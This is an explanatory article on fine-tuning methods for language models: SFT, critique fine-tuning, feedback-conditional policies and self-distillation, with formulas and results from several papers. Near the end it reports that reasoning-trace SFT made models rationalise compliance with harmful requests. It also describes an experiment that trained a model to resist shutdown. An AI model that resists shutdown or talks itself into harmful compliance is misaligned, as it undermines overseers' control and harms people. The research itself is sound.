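# Supervised fine-tuning, critique fine-tuning and feedback-conditioned training of language models

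## What the model is given and what it is trained to predict

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of documents teaches the model to continue almost any kind of text. Post-training on smaller, more carefully chosen collections then teaches it to use that general ability to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems.

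Much post-training data contains judgements as well as answers. A judgement may be a user's complaint, a critique written by a second model, the error message from a crashed program or a grader's mark. Four training methods can start from the same prompts, answers and judgements, but they differ in which text the model receives as input and which text it learns to predict. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to produce the answer. In critique fine-tuning (CFT), it learns to produce the judgement. A feedback-conditional policy (FCP) is a model trained to produce the answer when the judgement is in its input. In self-distillation, the model learns to answer without the judgement as it would have answered after reading it.

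### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of post-training, give Llama 3 as an example: its vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, and its pretraining data ran to more than 15 trillion. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response $o$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

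$$\pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $o_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Papers on post-training use "policy" and "model" almost interchangeably.

Training compares the model's prediction at each position with the token that came next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. The training program calculates how each weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Since the losses over a response add up to $-\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$, lowering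 their sum is equivalent to raising the probability of the response.

### Masking the loss

In pretraining every token counts towards the loss. In post-training a record is usually one long string, the prompt followed by the response, and developers attach a weight $m_t$ to each position:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open datasets, writes the loss in this form, with weight 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for tokens in the user's messages. Setting the weight to 0 is called masking. In a conversation of several turns, the model is trained to predict each reply with everything before it as context.

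Masked tokens still pass through the network and affect every later prediction. Training also changes how the model processes them, because the loss on later tokens depends on that processing. Masking only removes the model's predictions of the masked tokens from the loss. Masked text is therefore a condition for predicting the target, which is the text with weight 1.

Two papers show that a developer can choose which parts of a single response to train on. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) keeps wrong responses in the training data but masks everything in them except a short closing tag that marks the response as unverified. The model learns to label the wrong answer but is not trained to write it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) masks individual sentences inside responses that are otherwise targets. The masked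 sentences stay in place, so the later steps of the response have the same context. Masking those sentences worked better than only lowering their weight.

The usual practice is to mask the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reasons: the model should learn to respond to a question rather than predict it, and loss on the prompt directs training signal at the wrong target and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether this is the best choice. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and fine-tuned 525 models, covering five base models and three datasets. The conventional setting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) did not have the best average score in any of the fifteen combinations of model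 and dataset. The best setting's relative gain over it averaged 6.55% and ranged from 0.45% to 20.25%.

That figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternative, because it compares the best of 35 weightings, picked by their scores on the same benchmarks, with a single fixed one. Some of the advantage would appear by chance. The best weight for the prompt was still zero in 32 of 75 more specific comparisons. The study does show that the choice of mask affects results, and the methods that follow differ largely in that choice.

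### Sampling, rewards and divergence

Training responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model in its current state, and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as a human expert, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. On-policy responses contain the model's current mistakes, which is useful if there is a way to identify them. Off-policy responses may contain solutions that the model would rarely reach on its own.

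Reinforcement learning usually takes its feedback as a scalar reward, a single number for the whole response, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A number is easy to optimise but leaves out most of what a comment contains. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FCP, gives a hypothetical example in which one critique calls a response redundant but correct, another calls a response compact but full of typos, and both might become a reward of 0.8. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep the full critique to those that reduce it to one number.

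GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the scalar-reward method that serves as the baseline in much of this work. For one prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The method then computes an "advantage" for each response:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With four responses and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the successful response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in responses with negative advantages. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model near a reference version. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, regardless of where the mistake occurred. If all four responses fail, every reward equals the mean,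 so the group contributes nothing.

The penalty in GRPO is a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and otherwise its value can depend on which distribution comes first. Suppose a target distribution gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, while the model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence, with the target first, is 1.61, and the reverse divergence, with the model first, is 0.64. As the model's probability for the first answer approaches 1, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence approaches about 0.69. Minimising the forward divergence therefore pushes a model to cover everything the target contains, while minimising the reverse divergence lets it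 concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

Zeng and colleagues show that SFT minimises the forward KL divergence. Papers on self-distillation disagree about which direction to use. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) start from the reverse direction in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, while *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proposes a forward loss instead.

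### One triple, three objectives

The methods share the same basic data, a triple $(x, o, c)$ made up of a prompt $x$, a model's response $o$, and feedback $c$ from a person, another model or a piece of software. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the response comes from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$ and the feedback from an environment $p_{\text{env}}(c \mid x, o)$. The feedback depends on both the prompt and the response, since the same code can be right for one request and wrong for another.

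In an appendix they write three training objectives over these triples:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{CFT:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{env}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, o)\big]$$

$$\text{FCP:}\quad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{env}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

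The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over samples. The target is to the left of the bar, and the condition is to the right. The CFT line matches the objective that Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to predict a critique written by GPT-4o, given a question joined to an often faulty response.

The SFT line averages over all responses from the reference model, good and bad. Zeng and colleagues instead define SFT with responses from an expert, which is closer to how most developers use it. The formula is the same, but a model can learn something new from an expert and very little from an unsorted sample of its own output. Developers who do train a model on its own responses normally discard the bad ones first, a variant called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

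An example makes the three objectives concrete. The prompt, which follows one in the FCP paper, asks for a Python function that flattens a list of integers, so that nested lists become one plain list. The response and comment here are invented. The response is:

```
def flatten(lst):
    return [n for sub in lst for n in sub]
```

The comment is: "Correct for a list of lists, but deeper nesting breaks it."

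For SFT, the record contains the request, which is masked, and the code, which is the target. The comment is left out, and the model learns to give this half-right function as its answer. For CFT, the request and the code are masked and the comment is the target, so the model learns to spot the problem with nesting. For FCP, the record begins with the comment, between two special markers, followed by the request. Both are masked, and the code is again the target. The comment has to come before the code because the model predicts from left to right and can use only earlier text.

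SFT and FCP thus train the model to produce the same code, but SFT gives it only the request, while FCP also gives it the complaint about the code. After FCP training, a user who wants better code puts a favourable comment where the complaint was.

A comment in the input can also point to a fault that the target repairs. Tayal and colleagues describe feedback-conditioned training this way, using triples of an input, a critique of a first attempt and a revised answer. In FCP, the comment describes the target itself, including its faults. Given the comment "deeper nesting breaks it", a model trained on Tayal and colleagues' triples would write code that handles deeper nesting, while a model trained with FCP would write code that breaks on it.

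Self-distillation relies on the repairing role. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes using the model that has received feedback on its first attempt as a teacher for the same model without the feedback. In the version by Hübotter and colleagues, the model with feedback (the self-teacher) assigns new probabilities to each token of the original attempt rather than writing a new answer. Training then moves the model without feedback (the student) towards those probabilities.

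| Method | What is given | What is predicted | Where the feedback enters | Input at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $x$ | $o$ | Nowhere, or beforehand as a filter on the data | $x$ |
| CFT | $x$ and $o$ | $c$ | As the target | $x$ |
| FCP | $c$ and $x$ | $o$ | In the condition | $x$ and a favourable comment |
| Self-distillation | Student: $x$. Self-teacher: $x$ and $c$ | The self-teacher's next-token probabilities along $o$ | In the self-teacher's input only | $x$ |

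CFT differs from the other methods in the last column because the model is trained to write critiques but has to give answers when deployed. Any benefit therefore has to carry over from critiquing to answering.

### The analogy with control

Luo and colleagues match SFT to behaviour cloning, CFT to forward dynamics and FCP to inverse dynamics, three terms from the study of robots and other controlled systems. They take the scheme from *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna, 2023), which used simulated manipulation tasks with camera images as input. Behaviour cloning predicts an expert's action from the current observation. Forward dynamics predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. Inverse dynamics predicts the action from the observations before and after it. For example, given an image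 of a closed door and then one of the door open, an inverse-dynamics model must predict how the robot's arm moved in between.

The three objectives can be described by treating the prompt as the first observation, the response as the action and the feedback as the second observation. This analogy makes the objectives easier to remember, but it is loose in several respects.

In robotics, a second observation records the state of the world from which the robot must act next, whereas a comment is someone's opinion of a response. Two reviewers may comment differently on the same code, and in the single-turn setting nothing later depends on which comment is given. Another difference is that an inverse-dynamics model in robotics receives an outcome that has already happened, while an FCP at deployment receives a comment that nobody has made yet, which the user chooses as the outcome to aim for.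 In control, an FCP used this way would more naturally be called a goal-conditioned policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used all these objectives to pretrain an encoder, the part of a network that turns images into a compact description. They then froze the encoder and trained a small policy on top of it by behaviour cloning. They used the inverse-dynamics predictor only to pretrain the encoder, whereas the FCP is the model that answers users. Their main result was that inverse dynamics was the only pretraining objective to beat training from scratch consistently. Because that result comes from image encoders in six simulated environments, it gives little reason to expect FCP to beat SFT or CFT on language.

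### A toy case

As an illustration not taken from the papers, suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt: A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. A reviewer comments "correct" or "incorrect" on the response. The comment is "correct" with probability 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C.

On average, 1,000 sampled responses then include 200 of A, 300 of B and 500 of C. Of these, 180 of A, 240 of B and 50 of C receive the comment "correct", 470 in all. Average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so with enough samples and a sufficiently flexible model, each objective's solution can be found by counting.

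| Response | SFT on all samples | CFT: probability of "correct" | FCP given "correct" | FCP given "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

SFT on every sample trains the model to reproduce its original output frequencies. C remains the most frequent output, although it is nearly always wrong, because training did not use the comments.

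CFT recovers the reviewer's habits exactly, but it doesn't determine how the model chooses between A, B and C, because the loss has no term for producing a response. A real network uses the same weights to judge and to answer, so training on critiques will change its answers somehow, but the objective doesn't guarantee a shift towards A and B.

With "correct" in its input, FCP gives the responses probabilities of 180/470, 240/470 and 50/470. This follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of receiving the comment, then rescales the results to sum to one. The chance that a response receives "correct" rises from 0.47 to about 0.76. B is still more likely than A, even though A is more reliable, because B was more common originally. A method that maximised the chance of "correct" with no other constraint would choose A every time and reach 0.9. FCP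 only reweights the model's original probabilities, so a good response that the model almost never gave would remain rare.

RFT reaches the same result more simply. If a developer keeps the 470 responses marked "correct" and runs ordinary SFT on them, the model converges to 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11, and it needs no comment in its input afterwards. In this case, FCP's extra work adds only the last column, a model of how to answer badly on request. Any advantage over RFT would have to come from things the toy case leaves out: comments with more detail than "correct" or "incorrect", and a network in which training on the 530 discarded responses improves the answers to other prompts.

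Self-distillation has no column because the probabilities above do not determine its result. The result depends on what the self-teacher predicts after reading the comment, and therefore on how well the model could already use feedback before training.

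## Supervised fine-tuning: learning the response from the prompt

SFT trains $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)$, the same distribution that the model uses when it answers a user, with no extra comment in the input.

SFT also has practical advantages, according to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025): the loss is easy to optimise, developers can use the large stocks of demonstrations that already exist, and training is more stable than reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model learns nothing until it happens to produce a response that earns a reward, whereas in SFT it learns from demonstrations from the first step. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became the slogan for the case against SFT, still relied on SFT to prepare the model for RL. When the researchers applied RL directly to a base model, every run failed because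 the model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer in its output.

### An advantage fixed at 1

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat{A}(x,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that most quickly makes $o$ more likely, and the advantage $\hat{A}$ sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. SFT on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ moves the weights along

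$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[1 \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big]$$

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe SFT as a special case of the policy gradient in which the responses come from a fixed dataset and all have an advantage of 1.

The two changes have different effects. Suppose first that the responses still come from the model itself, and only the advantage is fixed at 1. The average gradient is then zero:

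$$\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

This is why SFT on all 1,000 samples in the toy case reproduced the original frequencies. A model learns from SFT only through the difference between the dataset and its own output.

When the responses come from a source other than the model, the SFT gradient can be rewritten as an average over the model's own responses by weighting each one by $\mathcal{D}(o \mid x) / \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$. If a response makes up a tenth of the data but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, its weight is 100. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards the responses it was least likely to give. This is useful when those responses contain something new, but risky if they differ only because the writer has different habits.

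A fixed advantage also means that the loss can't take into account how good a response is. It gives the same weight to a careful proof, a lucky guess and a wrong answer if all three are in the dataset. SFT also can't directly lower the probability of a bad response, which falls only when the probabilities of other responses rise, since the total must be 1. To use feedback, a developer has to apply it before training, by choosing which responses go into the data or by rewriting them.

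### Rejection sampling, and its overlap with the FCP

RFT is the simplest way to choose which responses to train on. It runs SFT only on the model's successful responses. In policy-gradient terms, it gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0.

RFT lacks GRPO's negative weights, and it also weights prompts differently. Suppose the model succeeds on one prompt once in four attempts and on another three times in four. RFT trains on one response to the harder prompt and three to the easier one. GRPO gives the single success an advantage of 1.73 and each of the three successes 0.58, so the successes on both prompts have the same total weight. Without correction, RFT favours problems that the model can already solve, so many developers keep only one success per prompt.

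The toy case gave RFT and the FCP the same solution, and the reason is general. Write $c^+$ for the comment "correct". A response reaches the filtered dataset if the model produces it and the reviewer approves it, so the kept responses follow the distribution

$$P(o \mid x, c^+) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(o' \mid x)\, p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o')}$$

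Luo and colleagues derive this same distribution as the optimum of the FCP when the comment in its input is $c^+$. RFT learns the FCP's response distribution for $c^+$ but not for other comments.

Luo and colleagues also prove that the same distribution solves an RL problem with reward $\log p_{\text{env}}(c^+ \mid x, o)$ and a KL penalty that keeps the model near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The proof also applies to RFT, so one round of filtering and imitation is, in the limit, a conservative form of RL. If the checker never errs, every kept response is correct, and no RL method could score higher on the prompts where the model succeeded at least once.

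Further rounds still help when the reviewer is fallible. In the toy case, a second round using fresh samples from the new model raises the chance of a "correct" rating from 0.76 to 0.84. After the fourth round, the model produces the more reliable response A more often than B, and the chance of a "correct" rating approaches its ceiling of 0.9.

The two methods differ in practice because data is limited and the model cannot fit each comment separately. RFT discards the 530 responses rated "incorrect", including any useful parts, such as a sound first half of a solution. The FCP trains on them under a different comment. Because one set of weights serves every comment, training on these responses also changes how the model responds to "correct". This may improve its responses if good and bad solutions have a lot in common, or worsen them if the model does not distinguish between the comments.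 RFT avoids that risk, but its model has no comment in the input for a user to adjust. The FCP of Luo and colleagues solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, when given an approving comment and 17.1% when given a damning one.

They also compared the two methods directly by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B with each on a fixed batch of responses. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% for the base model, 28.8% for the FCP and 30.4% for RFT. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the figures were 38.7%, 43.5% and 44.6%. RFT, the simpler method, scored higher on both sets, though the gaps are small and come from one base model. At this stage of training, the benefit of keeping the responses that RFT discarded did not outweigh the noise they added.

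### The charge that SFT memorises

The equivalence concerns prompts like those in the training data. The main objection to SFT concerns other prompts.

Chu and colleagues tested it with two tasks whose rules they could change. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as stated in the prompt. In V-IRL, a navigation task built on real street scenes, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. For the image versions, they also tested the model with the same rules but different images, using red cards after training on black ones, or routes in other cities after training in New York.

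They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

| Unfamiliar test | Initial checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
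| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this result as a clear answer to whether models learn rules or surface patterns.

The evidence that SFT can do harm is strong, especially the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. The evidence for RL is more mixed. RL gained only about three points with new card values, and in the text version that gain depended on letting the model retry after feedback from a verifier. The gain was 0.48 points with one round of verification and 5.99 with ten. RL also failed to restore the performance of a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT. In the image version of the card game, SFT never matched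 RL even on the training rules, despite ten further attempts with different settings, so its low scores there are not specific evidence of memorisation.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues reproduced the collapse and then examined what the model was getting wrong. They trained and tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts used other names, such as numbers.

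They support this diagnosis with a control, a "fake" version of the test that asked for the new names but accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 0 on the real test and 0.93 on the fake one. It could still solve the puzzle, but it ignored the sentence that renamed the moves. That sentence had been identical in every training example, so the loss had not rewarded attending to it.

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the sentence. In each training example, they replaced the four move names with random words and stated what the words meant. For the cards, they varied the values of the jack, queen and king but kept them at 10 or below. Separately, they replaced bare answers with chains of thought, which set out the reasoning before the answer. The table gives success rates for Qwen.

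| Training | Sokoban: training task | Moves renamed as random symbols | Bigger grid, two boxes | Cards: training task | Face cards worth 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| SFT, chains of thought | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
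| SFT, both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Lin and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts fixed the failures on renamed moves and on cards worth 7. But on the card values Chu and colleagues had used in their test, the score rose only from 0.06 to 0.07, presumably because the model had never practised arithmetic with numbers above 10. Chains of thought fixed this remaining failure.

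The comparison with RL also needs some care. On Sokoban with Llama, the RL run reached only 0.43 on the training task itself, so beating it is weak evidence against RL. On the five-card game with Llama, RL won by 0.37 to 0.23. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the same tests they report, which inflates the results for every method.

### Longer training, better data, stronger models

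Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, examined generalisation from mathematics to other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought, written by the larger Qwen3-32B and filtered for correct answers. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and weak or negative effects elsewhere. They then continued training for eight epochs. Scores on coding, science and instruction-following often fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Responses grew very long while scores were down and shortened as they improved.

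Repetition mattered more than the number of distinct examples. With 640 updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. But sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate damaged performance broadly, even in mathematics.

They then changed the data and kept the training schedule.

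| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long chains of thought | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the final write-up kept | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
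| Long chains of thought for an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the human solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Someone who had tested SFT only on that dataset would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. The last row is more surprising, because the game only involves combining numbers to reach a target. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned procedures, such as backtracking and checking, that it could use on other problems. The same data barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing even from the best data, although it copied the length of the reasoning.

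Training on long reasoning also made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 67.3% of responses to such requests, the model reasoned its way to complying, for instance by noting that the information was for educational purposes. The figure was 31.0% after training on the write-ups alone and 6.3% for the base model.

SFT did better than GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both used the same prompts, batch size and number of updates. Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The result also calls for caution because SFT trained the model on a larger model's solutions, while GRPO trained it only on its own attempts.

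### Where the good responses come from

Most defences of SFT are weakest on where the training responses come from. Lin and colleagues, for example, used chains of thought from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks. Their result shows that SFT can pass on a skill that RL produced, but not whether SFT could have produced that skill itself.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, come closest to isolating this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average over twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on the original model with one correct response per prompt, from either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the model they had just trained with RL. Both SFT models scored below the RL-trained model on the general tasks, but training on the RL-trained model's responses worked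 better than training on Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better than either source alone.

RL also trained on far more text, since it samples eight responses per prompt. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT the same number of correct responses as RL, about 39,000, it performed nearly as well. When they added about 98,000 incorrect responses to match RL's total, SFT performed as well as RL, and a 90:10 mixture of the two sources at that size performed better than RL.

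Incorrect responses helped, which conflicts with RFT's premise that they should be removed. Hou and colleagues suggest that the failed attempts contain sound intermediate steps. But as the toy case showed, SFT on a model's unfiltered responses converges to that model. The large dataset from the RL-trained model is close to a full record of its behaviour, so SFT on it should produce a good copy, which will generalise about as well as the original.

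Their general scores may also reflect how the model formats its answers, not only how well it reasons. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, they report 9.2 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Luo and colleagues measured 49.7. The gap is so large that the scoring program probably often failed to find the model's answer. If so, part of RL's advantage, and of SFT's recovery, comes from learning to present answers in the expected form.

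The slogan is therefore wrong as a claim about the loss function. In these experiments, SFT generalises about as well as RL when the prompts are varied, training is long enough and the responses contain good reasoning to copy. A developer who already has such data has little reason to avoid SFT. The replies are less useful to a developer without it, because somebody has to produce the good responses first, and in two of the three papers they came partly from RL.

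### Proximal SFT: limiting the size of each change

Zhu and colleagues left the data alone and changed the objective. They borrowed the clipping rule from PPO, the RL algorithm on which GRPO is based. Proximal SFT keeps a recent snapshot of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and for each token in the target computes the ratio

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})}$$

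It then maximises, with the advantage still fixed at 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\min\big(r_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big)\big]$$

Just after a snapshot, the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as in ordinary SFT. Once a token's probability has risen by more than the fraction $\epsilon$, its gradient becomes zero. With Zhu and colleagues' setting of 0.28, a token that started at 0.10 gets no gradient above 0.128 until training refreshes the snapshot. Unlikely tokens reach the limit soonest, because a small absolute rise in their probability is a large relative one. Ordinary SFT also produces the strongest gradients on these tokens. Because training keeps refreshing the snapshot, the rule limits how fast the model can change but not how far. Zhu and colleagues found that a fixed snapshot restricted what the model could learn.

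After training on long mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 48.0 on mathematics with ordinary SFT and 47.0 with Proximal SFT. Across seven benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 59.9 before this training, 57.9 after ordinary SFT and 61.3 after Proximal SFT. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 52.7, 50.5 and 59.3. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT did not help either model.

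Most of the difference comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about form. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen's score from 73.9 to 54.4, while Proximal SFT left it at 73.0. That gap accounts for nearly four-fifths of Proximal SFT's advantage outside mathematics on Qwen, and IFEval accounts for well over half of the advantage on Llama. The method mainly protects an ability that the model already had, which is useful but isn't the kind of generalisation that Chu and colleagues tested. The protection is also easy to lose. When Zhu and colleagues began with a short phase of ordinary SFT, the mathematics average rose to 48.2 but IFEval fell to 55.1.

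Proximal SFT also gave a better starting point for RL. After the same RL stage, the Qwen model that started from Proximal SFT scored 53.3 on mathematics and 64.1 on other tasks, while the other version scored 52.4 and 59.9.

### Training on the reason for a behaviour

Developers can also put the judgement into the response itself, by including an explanation of why the response takes the form it does. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this on behaviours simple enough to measure. They took the idea from Anthropic's study *Teaching Claude Why*.

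In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to box its final answers, using mathematics problems. When they then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions, it boxed 10.3% of its answers, apparently because it had learned to use boxes for mathematics. Adding the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}" to each training response raised the rate to 94.5%. When they masked the boxed answer, so that the loss covered the sentence but not the box, the rate was 97.4%. The model had learned to write the sentence and then follow it.

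One control complicates that explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the reason with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The content of the reason clearly adds to the effect, since no filler came near 94.5%, but some of it comes from merely having an extra sentence there.

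The other two behaviours, which they taught to Qwen3.5-4B, needed fuller reasoning. These were concern for animal welfare, scored on 200 new prompts, and resistance to being shut down, scored in 36 simulated conversations. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote responses that showed the behaviour, then rewrote them to make the reasons more explicit. A third, "stripped" set kept the practical recommendations but replaced the reasons with ordinary ones. Both fuller sets produced more concern for animals than the stripped set, and the explicit rewrites produced the strongest resistance to shutdown. But the stripped responses still argued against shutdown on operational grounds, so the experiment compares different kinds of reasons and doesn't test the effect of giving no reasons. Inoculation prompting also adds explanatory text to training data, but puts it in the prompt, so the model reads it without learning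 to write it.

The choice of model to write the reasons also matters. When the student model rewrote GPT-4.1's responses, it kept more of its accuracy on GPQA but acquired the behaviour less strongly. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, lowered it only slightly. The writer's similarity to the student seems to matter more than its strength, which is expected because the loss gives the most weight to text the student was unlikely to produce.

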